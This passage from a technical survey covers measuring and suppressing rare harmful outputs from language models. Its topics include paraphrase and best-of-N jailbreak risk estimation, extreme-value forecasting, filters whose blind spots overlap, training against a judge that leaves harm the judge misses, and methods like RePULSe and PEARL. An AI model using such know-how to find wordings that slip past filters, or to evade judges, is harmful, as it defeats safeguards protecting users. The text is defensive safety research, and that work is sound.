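Separate tests need prompts worded as users would word them, because small changes in wording can have large effects. Angell and colleagues asked xAI's Grok-3 model to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request in StrongREJECT. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests related to biosecurity, which left 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases. The researchers then used importance sampling to estimate the query-level risk of each paraphrase. For many requests, the risk varied by several orders of magnitude among paraphrases of the same request.

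One of the requests is for help spreading hostility towards foreigners. The table compares its original wording with the paraphrase that had the highest estimated risk for each model. These paraphrases make the same request in similar words and contain no jailbreak.

| Model | Risk of original | Risk of riskiest paraphrase | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.000093% | 19% | about 200,000-fold |
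| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000013% | 28% | about 2,000,000-fold |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% | about 2,000-fold |

The two lowest figures are too small to check by counting, and importance sampling can miss some kinds of harm. The increase for Qwen2.5-7B is more certain because both of its rates are high enough to check by counting.

Picking the highest of 25 estimates also favours those that are too high by chance. To check for this, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 100 original requests and 100 answers to the riskiest paraphrase of each. With Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the originals and 61% of the paraphrases led to at least one harmful answer. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The riskiest paraphrases are therefore riskier than the originals, but not all of the difference comes from wording, because some of the published paraphrases drop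 a detail of the original request.

A single risky wording can dominate the average. Suppose that users choose equally often among the original request and its 25 paraphrases, and that for Phi-4 all but the riskiest have the same risk as the original. The average is then

(0.19 + 25 × 0.00000093) ÷ 26 = 0.0073,

or about 0.7%. A tester who measured only the original wording would report a rate almost 8,000 times too low, however many answers they sampled. A tester who picked one of the 26 wordings at random would miss the risky one 96% of the time.

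### The chance of meeting a riskier prompt

Since a few prompts can carry most of the risk, developers may want to know how likely users are to send a prompt that is riskier than some limit. Let F(t) be the share of prompts with a query-level risk of at most t. If n new prompts arrive independently from the same source, they are all at or below t with probability F(t)ⁿ, so

P(at least one prompt above t) = 1 − F(t)ⁿ.

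If 0.1% of prompts are above t, a test with 100 prompts has a 10% chance of including at least one. With 1,000 prompts, the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost 100%.

Angell and colleagues used this formula to make forecasts from their paraphrases. They randomly assigned 30% of the paraphrases to an evaluation set and 70% to a set that stood in for deployment. They estimated F(t) as the share of evaluation prompts at or below each level of risk. The forecasts closely matched the deployment set at several risk levels.

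The random split made this test easier than a real forecast. The chance that all 25 paraphrases of a request would be in the deployment set was about 1 in 7,500, so almost every request had at least one paraphrase in the evaluation set. The result shows the method can forecast the risk of new wordings of known requests. To test it on new requests, researchers would have to keep all the paraphrases of each request in the same set.

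Counting also says nothing about risks higher than any in the evaluation set. If no test prompt is above t, the estimate of F(t) is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero for any number of new prompts. That is too optimistic. After m test prompts with none above t, the 95% upper limit on the probability of meeting one among n new prompts is

1 − 0.05^(n/m).

With 1,000 test prompts, the limit is 26% for the next 100 prompts and 95% for the next 1,000. Developers who expect millions of prompts need a way to extend F(t) beyond the risks they have observed.

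### Extending the tail

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled answer shows the behaviour of interest. When the behaviour is a harmful output, this is the query-level risk. The method has four steps:

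1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n would exceed, and convert that score back to a probability.

The line in step 3 is

log(share of prompts above the score) = a × score + b,

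where a is negative. Setting the share to 1/n gives

forecast score = −(log n + b) ÷ a.

Jones and colleagues print this last formula with the sign of b reversed.

The straight line comes from a result about maxima. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three standard distributions. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, so the fit is an assumption that has to be tested.

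A simplified example with two points shows how the extension works. Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a risk above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a risk above 1%. Between these points, −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If the line continues, every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides it by 1.5 again. The middle column below gives the resulting forecasts, and the other columns give the forecasts if the one-in-1,000 risk is 0.5% or 2% instead.

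| Number of prompts | Forecast from 0.5% | Forecast from 1% | Forecast from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1.7% | 4.6% | 10.9% |
| 100,000 | 4.4% | 12.9% | 28.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.2% | 25.6% | 49.1% |

In a test with 1,000 prompts, the one-in-1,000 risk depends on one or two prompts, and it could easily be half or twice as large in another sample from the same source. Fitting the line to ten prompts reduces this problem, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are still sensitive to which prompts the evaluation set contains.

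The highest risk among n prompts matters most when people reuse prompts. The hypothetical service receives a million harmful requests a day and is expected to produce 100 harmful outputs. If the riskiest request has a 25.6% chance of producing a harmful output, it adds about 0.26 to the expected total when one person sends it once, and about 2,560 when 10,000 people each do so.

### How close the forecasts came

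Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training against harmful requests wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared these forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts. When forecasting the probability of at least one harmful output, they used deployment sets of up to 500,000 prompts by reusing some of the 100,000.

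The table gives their average errors as factors. A factor of 10 means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast quantity | Tail fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk among n prompts | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Probability of at least one harmful output, one answer per prompt | 19 | 330 |

Fitting only the tail is clearly better, but an average error of a factor of 47 is still large. The forecast of the highest risk was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of about 2,500 or more. Larger evaluation sets helped, with 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten.

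The forecasts were below the actual maximum only 34% of the time. A forecast set at exactly the risk that one prompt in n exceeds would fall below the maximum among n prompts about 63% of the time, so these forecasts tended to be too high. Overestimating is the less dangerous error for a safety decision.

Most of these tests used a substitute for the probability of a harmful answer. To save computation, Jones and colleagues used the probability that the model would give one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, which they could calculate without sampling. To measure the share of prompts above a threshold, they used the probability of a key word from that sentence, given the words before it. A model can convey the same information in many other sentences, so the probability of the fixed one can be far below the query-level risk. Angell and colleagues criticise this shortcut and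 suggest estimating the query-level risk by importance sampling instead.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test closer to the real quantity. They sampled 100 answers, or in some cases 500, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts about several substances, and counted the answers that contained the key word. Their forecast of the highest risk was typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of about 3 when they used the highest risk in the evaluation set as the forecast. This is encouraging, but the deployment sets had at most 10,000 prompts, and an answer can contain the key word without giving useful instructions.

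In another experiment, which covered ordinary use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts. The researchers forecast the highest probability that it would choose an undesirable action, such as seeking power. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the research, gives an average error of 0.05 for the tail fit and 0.12 for simpler methods. The questions that need a forecast are those where no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, and on these the paper gives closer errors of 0.14 and 0.18, respectively.

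Anthropic describes forecasting from a few thousand queries to millions. The experiments went up to about three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, which is roughly the gap between 1,000 test prompts and one day of harmful requests at the hypothetical service. A year of harmful requests would be 365 times as many, so the line would have to extend about another 2.6 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to such volumes but say that checking it would be prohibitively expensive.

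### Why a forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on prompts from real users and got less favourable results. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast made from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was about 60 times too low.

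Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast error by cause. One source is noise from the particular prompts in the sample, which differs between models only in scale. With ten prompts in the fit and the usual way of assigning shares to them, this noise raises the forecast on average. Another source is a tail that isn't straight. The forecast is too low if risks rise faster than the line and too high if they level off.

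The forecast can also be too low because the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a much riskier kind, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of them. In that case, the line is fitted only to ordinary prompts, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts would include about ten of the riskier kind. Even a perfect straight-line fit to the ordinary prompts would not reveal this risk.

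Differences in the prompts could explain why Jones and colleagues more often overestimated the risk while Schwarzer and Niekum underestimated it. Jones and colleagues generated all their prompts for a substance from the same instructions, so each set was probably fairly uniform. Real users ask for many different things in many different ways, so a small sample of their requests is more likely to miss important ones. The two studies also measured different behaviours, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

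More elaborate curve fitting can't solve the problem if common prompts carry little information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, use the evaluation set to make a forecast for the deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. They exclude any change that would improve the forecast by making a prompt riskier.

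In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold, or roughly eightfold in the error itself. On the toxic prompts from WildChat, the median reduction in squared error was 3.3-fold, or less than twofold in the error itself. These results come from small models and artificial tasks or narrow measures of harm. The training set must also be large enough to include the rare kinds of prompt, and developers may not have found those yet.

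### When traffic changes

All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it fails. They expect past queries to be representative for many kinds of risk, though they note that attackers can adapt their prompts to the model and that users may find new uses for it.

The expected number of harmful outputs can change a great deal without any change in the model. In the hypothetical service, suppose that 1% of the harmful requests switch to a wording with a 19% risk, like the riskiest paraphrase for Phi-4. The average rate becomes

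0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0020,

and the expected number rises from 100 to about 2,000 a day. The volume of requests and the share that ask for harm are the same as before, so a developer who monitored only those would not notice.

A statistical interval from the original test does not account for differences between the test prompts and future traffic. It describes how much the result could vary between samples from one source, and a larger sample narrows the interval without making the source more like next month's traffic. Developers can instead calculate the expected number of harmful outputs under several assumptions about future traffic, then update the forecast as new prompts arrive. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, which would also show whether the risk still follows the fitted line.

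### Users who try again

Some users send the same request again after a refusal. The expected number of harmful outputs accounts for this if the request count includes every attempt. The number of people who eventually receive a harmful answer, however, depends on how risk varies between prompts.

Suppose the average risk of a harmful answer is 1% and each user sends one prompt 100 times. If every prompt has the same risk, about 63% of the prompts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) will produce at least one harmful answer. If some prompts are much riskier than others, the share is lower, as in the earlier ten-prompt example.

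This variation can be conveniently described by a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which is a distribution of probabilities with an average of a ÷ (a + b). When a is small, many prompts have a risk close to zero. With Beta(0.1, 9.9), for example, the average risk is 1%, but half the prompts have a risk below about 1 in 16,000.

For a prompt drawn at random from this distribution, the chance that the next answer is harmful after i harmless ones is

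a ÷ (a + b + i).

Each harmless answer is evidence that the prompt is one of the safer ones. With Beta(0.1, 9.9), the chance is 1% on the first attempt and 0.09% after 100 harmless answers. Multiplying the chances of a harmless answer at each attempt gives the expected at-least-one rate for k attempts:

1 − [b ÷ (a + b)] × [(b + 1) ÷ (a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + k − 1) ÷ (a + b + k − 1)].

| Attempts per prompt | All prompts have a 1% risk | Risks follow Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
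|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

If 1,000 users each submitted a different prompt 100 times, they would receive about 1,000 harmful answers in total in both cases. About 634 users would receive at least one if every prompt had the same risk, and about 217 would if the risks followed the beta distribution.

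Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N*, use this model to predict the at-least-one rate for many attempts from a smaller number. Testers make n attempts with each prompt, count the harmful answers, and find the values of a and b that make those counts most probable. The predicted rate for N attempts is then

1 − (1 − observed rate for n attempts) × (n ÷ N)ᵃ.

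In the example, the rate for 100 attempts is 21.7% and a is 0.1, so the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.783 × 0.1^0.1, or 37.8%. The exact figure is 37.3%.

Feng and colleagues tested the estimator on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, using two models, three ways of generating jailbreaks and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the at-least-one rate for 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the detailed results support 1.66.) A simpler method, which treats each request's observed rate as its true risk, had an average error of 12.04 points. It underestimates the at-least-one rate because it predicts that a request with no harmful answers in 100 attempts will never produce one.

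In six of the twelve combinations of model, jailbreak and judge, the true rate for 1,000 attempts was above 97%, which left little room for a prediction to be too low. In the other six, the average error was 2.5 points for the estimator and 17.3 points for the simpler method. The estimator's largest error was 6 points. It still worked fairly well when it used only 40 of the 159 requests, with an average error of 2.9 points.

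These tests extended the number of attempts only tenfold, and they used jailbreaks, which made harmful answers much more common than plain requests do. Feng and colleagues point out that the fitted values of a and b apply only to the requests, attack and judge in the test. Different data could change every prediction. The model also assumes that attempts are independent, as the formula for equal risks does.

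The counts that Broadwater and Broadwater published for 5,694 prompts from AIRBench allow a harder test of the beta model. With a and b chosen to match the average rate and the number of failing prompts after five answers per prompt, the model can be used to forecast how many prompts fail after 150, thirty times as many. The forecast for Qwen 2.5 7B is about 1,460 failing prompts, compared with 1,554 in the separate run of 150 answers. For Gemma 3n E4B, it is about 210, compared with 290. These forecasts are much closer than those that assume equal risks, under which nearly all prompts would fail for Qwen and about 61% for Gemma. However, the beta model's forecasts are too low both times, and the relative error is larger for Gemma, which fails more rarely.

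## Deciding on further suppression and checking that it worked

Whether a residual rate is too high depends on how many harmful outputs the model produces at that rate and how much damage each one does. A rate that is acceptable for mild insults may be far too high for help with a weapon.

### Setting a tolerable rate

For each kind of harm, developers choose how many events they can tolerate in a given period, then divide by the number of relevant requests in that period:

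tolerable rate = tolerable events ÷ relevant requests.

The relevant requests are the kind that the test prompts represent. If the test used only harmful requests, developers should divide by the number of harmful requests, not all traffic. The limits and volumes in this table are invented examples.

| Harm | Tolerable events | Relevant requests | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild insults | 1,000 a day | 1,000,000 a day | 1 in 1,000 |
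| Useful help with fraud | 1 a day | 1,000,000 a day | 1 in 1 million |
| Useful help with a weapon | 5% chance of any in a year | 1,000 a day | about 1 in 7 million |

The hypothetical service in the previous section produces 100 harmful outputs a day from a million harmful requests. If its developers can tolerate only one a day, the rate must fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million.

Developers should compare the tolerable rate with the upper bound on the measured rate, not with the estimate. Suppose the tolerable rate is 1 in 10,000 and a test finds 5 harmful answers in 100,000. The estimate is half the tolerable rate, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.05 in 10,000, so the model fails. It would have passed with 4 harmful answers. If a model's true rate were exactly the tolerable rate, this test would produce an estimate below that rate 46% of the time, but an upper bound below it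 only 3% of the time.

If the lower bound is above the limit, the model needs further suppression or another safeguard. If the limit lies between the two bounds, more samples may show whether the rate is above or below it. The bounds also have to allow for judge errors and for differences between the test prompts and real traffic, neither of which is reduced by taking more samples.

### Training, filtering or accepting the remainder

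Further training works wherever the model runs. It protects people who download an open model and run it without any filter, and it adds no delay to each answer. Its main drawback is that it can change the model's answers to harmless requests too.

A filter is a classifier that checks each answer before the user sees it. Developers can add or update one for a new kind of failure without retraining the language model. If a filter catches 95% of the 100 harmful outputs a day, five remain, so a filter alone would have to catch 99% to meet the limit of one. Developers could also meet the limit by using training to cut the 100 to 10 and a filter to catch 90% of those. They can instead monitor answers after delivery, which does not stop the first harmful output but can reveal a failure before many users encounter it.

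Accepting the remaining harmful outputs makes sense when the harm is slight and further suppression would make the model much less helpful. The hypothetical service receives 999 million harmless requests a day. If further training removed 99 harmful outputs a day but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0.1% to 0.2%, it would cause about 10,000 needless refusals for each harmful output prevented. A filter that wrongly blocked one harmless answer in 10,000 would block about 1,000 of them for each harmful output it caught. Such a tradeoff would be poor if the harmful outputs were mild insults, but it could be worthwhile if they helped someone with a weapon.

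Developers can also change the decoding settings or the system prompt. *SafeTune* (d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search over temperature, truncation, repetition penalty, answer length and three system prompts. For Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model, the search significantly reduced the share of harmful answers and made the answers more relevant. However, the test covered only two prompts, with a separate search for each, and the same classifier guided the search and scored the result. Each configuration got five answers per prompt, so the lowest nonzero rate the search could measure was 20%.

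### When filters share the same blind spots

Two filters that each miss 5% of harmful outputs would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found that such errors overlap. The paper studied Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Jev classifies the answers it is confident about, and a stronger model can review the rest.

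On a public set of human-labelled answers, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones (11.2%), and Llama-Guard-3, an open classifier, confidently passed 10.9%. Llama-Guard-3 passed 15 of the 30 that Jev missed, whereas it would have passed about 3 if their errors were independent. If a developer released only the answers that both classifiers confidently passed, 5.6% of harmful outputs would get through, compared with about 1.2% with independent errors.

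Raising Jev's confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.99 cut its confident misses to 1.9% of harmful answers, but the stronger model would then have to review 63% of all answers. Stronger models may not catch the confident misses either. In a separate human audit, reviewers judged 10 answers harmful that Jev had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. The sample is small, and the two reviewers did not initially agree that any of the 10 was harmful. Some of the misses that Jev and the stronger models share may therefore be answers that people also disagree about.

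A filter can also tend to miss the same kinds of harmful answers that the model still produces. If developers train the model against a judge, training mainly removes the harmful answers that the judge recognises. Lee, Moon and colleagues used the probability from one judge, Jev, as the reward in 11 training runs on two open models and measured the remaining harm with a separate classifier, Qwen3Guard. In the main run on Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. The number of these answers fell in all 11 runs, but in most comparisons they made up a growing share of the remaining harm.

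A developer who trains a model against a judge and then uses the same judge as a filter should therefore expect the filter to catch a smaller share of harmful outputs than it did before training. Suppose the model produced 100 harmful outputs before training and the filter missed 5 of them. If the model produces 10 after training and the filter misses 2, the filter's catch rate has dropped from 95% to 80%.

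Traffic can also change after developers set a filter's threshold. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a threshold that keeps adjusting to control the average toxicity of the worst outputs. In the test, simulated outputs became more toxic over time. A toxicity classifier provided the labels in place of humans, and a deliberately biased version of the same classifier served as the machine judge. The test therefore evaluates the adjustment mechanism but not how well it would work with real human labels.

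### What suppression costs in helpfulness

Lee, Moon and colleagues also measured how training changed the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 safe prompts that models tend to refuse. The table gives the results of two training runs for each method. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on ordinary instructions.

| Model and reward | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Refusals of safe prompts | Preferred to original |
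|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Llama, safety only | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 23%, 34% |
| Llama, safety and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59%, 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Qwen, safety only | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 17%, 20% |
| Qwen, safety and helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44%, 47% |

Refusals rose sharply for Qwen, even though the safety-only reward already penalised refusals of harmless and borderline prompts. Refusals fell for Llama, so better safety does not always mean more refusals. Llama's answers still became less helpful, but adding a helpfulness score to the reward more than reversed that loss. Paired runs of the same method differed widely, so developers have to test the exact version they plan to release.

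These tests show how large the side effects of suppression can be. They used greedy decoding, so the shares of harmful outputs are not residual rates under sampling.

### RePULSe

If developers choose further training, ordinary reinforcement learning will rarely sample the outputs that most need correcting. Zhao and colleagues address this with RePULSe ("Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences"), which trains a second model, the sampler, to produce low-reward outputs while the main model learns to avoid them.

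The sampler aims for this target distribution:

target probability of answer y ∝ p(y) × exp(−B × reward of y),

where p(y) is the main model's current probability of the answer and B controls how strongly the target favours low rewards. The factor p(y) directs the sampler towards bad answers that the main model is still relatively likely to give. Suppose that a bad answer has a probability of 0.0001, its reward is 10 points below that of the good answer, and B is 1. The target multiplies the odds of the bad answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to 69%.

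The sampler's training penalises it for leaving out any part of the target, because it needs to cover many kinds of bad output. Importance weights partly correct for the remaining differences between the sampler and the target. The main model then trains on a loss with two parts:

loss = −(average reward of its own answers) + A × (average log p(y) over answers y from the target).

Lowering the first part raises the average reward. Lowering the second makes the low-reward answers less probable, and A sets how much this matters.

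The two-output model used earlier to explain why training slows down also shows why this could help. If the sampler produces only the bad output, the second part of the loss changes its probability at the rate

dp/dt = −2A × p × (1 − p)².

Ordinary reinforcement learning has p² in place of p. With p, each tenfold reduction takes the same time when p is small, about 1.15 ÷ A. With A = 0.1, reducing p from 0.01% to 0.001% takes about 12 units of training time, compared with 45,000 for ordinary reinforcement learning. This is an ideal case. With the target above, the decline slows again once p is well below 1 in 22,000, because most of the target's probability is then on the good output.

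In the two-token experiment, RePULSe kept lowering the total probability of bad outputs with almost no loss of average reward, while ordinary reinforcement learning soon stalled. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, and an output counted as bad if it contained a word from a fixed list, mostly swear words. The experiment had no penalty for drifting from the original model, and typical outputs near the end of training were repetitions such as "member member". The experiment shows that the method can suppress rare outputs, but not that the model stays useful.

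With a KL penalty, the model with the best possible balance of reward and penalty still has some probability of bad outputs, so reducing that probability further must make the balance worse. Zhao and colleagues call this balance the return and judge a method by how much return it loses for a given reduction in bad outputs.

### RePULSe on larger models

This trade-off was tested on two instruction-tuned models. Both were trained on 20,000 prompts, a mix of ordinary requests and requests designed to provoke harmful answers.

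| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM-135M | Llama-3.2-1B |
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Output counts as bad if reward is below | −5 | −7 |
| Held-out prompts × answers each | 10,000 × 5 | 2,500 × 4 |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe draws one set of samples from each of its two models at every step. All methods got the same total number of samples to keep the comparison fair, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. It still gave a better trade-off than ordinary reinforcement learning and the other baselines. For the smaller model, the advantage appeared only at low probabilities of bad outputs. When every method made the same number of updates, RePULSe's advantage was larger.

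RePULSe also appeared to make the models more resistant to an automated attack that searches for text to add to a prompt. This test used only 10 held-out prompts, and an attack counted as successful if at least one of 1,000 answers scored below the threshold.

The main weakness of these results is that the same reward model was used for training and for identifying bad outputs in the test. Testing on held-out prompts showed that the improvement extends to new requests, but it can't detect harmful answers that the reward model scores too highly. The two-token experiment was stronger in this respect because its word list was separate from the reward. The larger tests also left some bad outputs uncounted, because their thresholds were set low enough that most outputs below them were plainly bad.

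Each test was also too small to measure very low rates. Even if all the answers were independent and none were bad, the upper bound on the rate would be about 6 in 100,000 for the smaller model, which gave 50,000 answers, and about 3 in 10,000 for the larger model, which gave 10,000.

RePULSe did well partly because the models had little left to gain from training, so making half as many updates did little harm. With weaker KL penalties, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe did far worse than baselines that made twice as many updates. The sampler may also work poorly if the original model rarely gives bad outputs, as is usual after safety training, because it then has few examples to learn from. Developers also have to keep the sampler secure, since a capable one would be a model trained to produce harmful outputs.

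### Training on the worst outcomes

Reward transformation is a simpler way to put more weight on bad answers. It replaces the reward r with, for example, r − exp(−r), which barely changes a reward of 5 but turns a reward of −5 into about −153. A bad answer then affects training much more strongly, but only if the model produces one. Zhao and colleagues used reward transformation as a baseline and found that RePULSe gave a better trade-off at low probabilities of bad outputs.

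Another approach trains on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average reward of the worst share s of answers. If 95% of answers have a reward of 1 and 5% have a reward of −9, the overall average is 0.5. The worst 10% contains equal numbers of good and bad answers, so the CVaR at s = 10% is −4. An equivalent formula is

CVaR = maximum over t of [t − (average of max(t − reward, 0)) ÷ s].

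The best t is the reward that separates the worst share of answers from the rest. Training can therefore adjust t along with the model instead of ranking the answers in each batch.

CVaR with a large s still gives little weight to very rare failures. If 1 answer in 10,000 has a reward of −9 and the rest have a reward of 1, the CVaR at s = 10% is 0.99, and removing every bad answer would raise it only to 1. Setting s to 0.01% would focus training on the failures, but a method that samples from the model would have to discard about 9,999 of every 10,000 answers.

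Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model whose operator can choose s after training. A small network converts the chosen s into adjustments to some of the model's parameters. In their main experiments, they trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, at five values of s from 10% to 90%.

On a safety task, the worst 20% of the original model's answers scored −2.83 on average, where higher is safer. Training only at s = 90% raised this to 5.57, training only at s = 10% raised it to 8.48, and the adjustable model reached 8.54. A separate judge model also rated the adjustable model about as highly as models trained for one value of s. These results show that focusing on worse outcomes can improve them. However, the strictest setting still averages across a tenth of all answers, so the results provide no evidence about failures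 that occur once in 10,000 answers or less often.

### Training from partly harmful answers

PEARL, a later method from *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), puts the model in the middle of a bad answer instead of waiting for it to start one. The researchers save bad answers from a misbehaving model, cut them off at random points and let the model being trained continue them. Training rewards continuations that recover and penalises those that continue the bad behaviour. The model also answers the same prompts from the beginning.

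In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code to make it misbehave, after which 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended prompts were misaligned. They then compared ways of suppressing the behaviour and tested whether it returned when they fine-tuned the model on insecure code again.

| Method | Misaligned answers after suppression | After 18,000 more insecure-code examples |
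|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.83% | 14.82% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3.15% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 1.02% | under 2% |

Both reinforcement-learning methods in this comparison began with brief supervised fine-tuning. Without it, the rates right after suppression were 0.25% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.13% for PEARL. With 100 answers to each of eight prompts, these rates differ by about one answer, so PEARL's immediate advantage is much less certain than its lasting one.

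Harmless training can also bring back a suppressed behaviour. In another experiment, GPT-OSS-20B had learned to follow planted hints to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. After supervised fine-tuning to suppress this, the hints still changed 5.9% of the answers it otherwise got right. Further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised this to 11.1%. With PEARL instead of supervised fine-tuning, the rate rose from 2.0% to 4.1%. Developers therefore need to measure the residual rate again after any later training, even if it is unrelated to safety.

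However, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL on the smaller Qwen3-4B after 2,000 new examples of the hint-following behaviour. The tests were also too small to measure rates near 1 in 10,000.

### Planning a before-and-after test

To check that suppression worked, testers should measure the old and new models in the same way. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the change, the number of independent answers needed from each model is approximately

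n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. This table shows the result for an old rate of 1 in 10,000.

| New rate | Answers per model | Expected harmful answers, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 471,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 107,000 | 11 and 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 81,000 | 8 and fewer than 1 |

A large reduction is easier to detect than a small one, but detecting a reduction does not show that the new rate is below the limit. If 81,000 answers from the new model include no harmful ones, the 95% upper bound on its rate is still about 1 in 27,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in a million takes about 3 million answers with no harmful ones.

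Even a model that meets the limit can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is 1 in 2 million, 3 million answers have only a 22% chance of containing no harmful ones. For that chance to reach 80%, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 13 million. Testers can instead plan a larger test that allows some harmful answers. With 19.4 million answers and at most 12 harmful ones, the upper bound is still 1 in a million, and a model with a true rate of 1 in 2 million has about an 82% chance of passing. Testers have to choose the plan before sampling, since extending a test after a bad result weakens the bound.

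These numbers apply to independent answers, so testers who sample many answers to each prompt need more answers in total or have to limit their claim to those prompts. Comparing both models prompt by prompt on the same prompts can make the estimated difference more precise, because part of the variation between prompts cancels out.

### Keeping the test separate from the training

The test prompts should not have been used to train the model or to choose between versions of it. Testers should also avoid picking prompts only because the old model failed on them once, since some of those failures would disappear on a retest even without further training.

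The test also needs a judge that played no part in the training. In one comparison, Lee, Moon and colleagues kept Jev as the judge but turned its probability into a reward of 0 or 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. But the rate of answers that Qwen3Guard judged harmful and Jev confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, an increase that the HarmBench rate alone would not have shown.

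A single new judge may not be enough to check that suppression worked. When WildGuard, another open classifier, supplied the reward, the rate of harmful answers that WildGuard confidently passed did not clearly change when measured with Qwen3Guard. Measured with gpt-oss-120b, the rate rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run. Most of the answers behind the increase opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content, and Qwen3Guard rarely marked these as unsafe.

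New judges can also flag harmless answers. In the human audit of models trained on Jev's reward, reviewers found that only 13.3% of the answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged were harmful. People therefore need to check the flagged answers, ideally without knowing whether each came from the old or the new model.

If the target rate is too low to measure by direct counting, testers need an estimator that played no part in the training. RePULSe's sampler could serve as a proposal model for importance sampling, but both the training and the test would miss any kind of harm that it fails to produce. Suppose training cuts the harm that the sampler finds to one output per million harmful requests but leaves another kind at 20 per million. An estimate from the same sampler would probably be about one per million, although the true rate would be 21 per million.

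Testers can use the steering method of Angell and colleagues as a separate check if they retune it for the new model, whose remaining failures may be of different kinds. Weighted Ensemble, from Liu, Didier and colleagues, doesn't need an altered model. Testers should also check whichever estimator they use against answers sampled directly from the new model.

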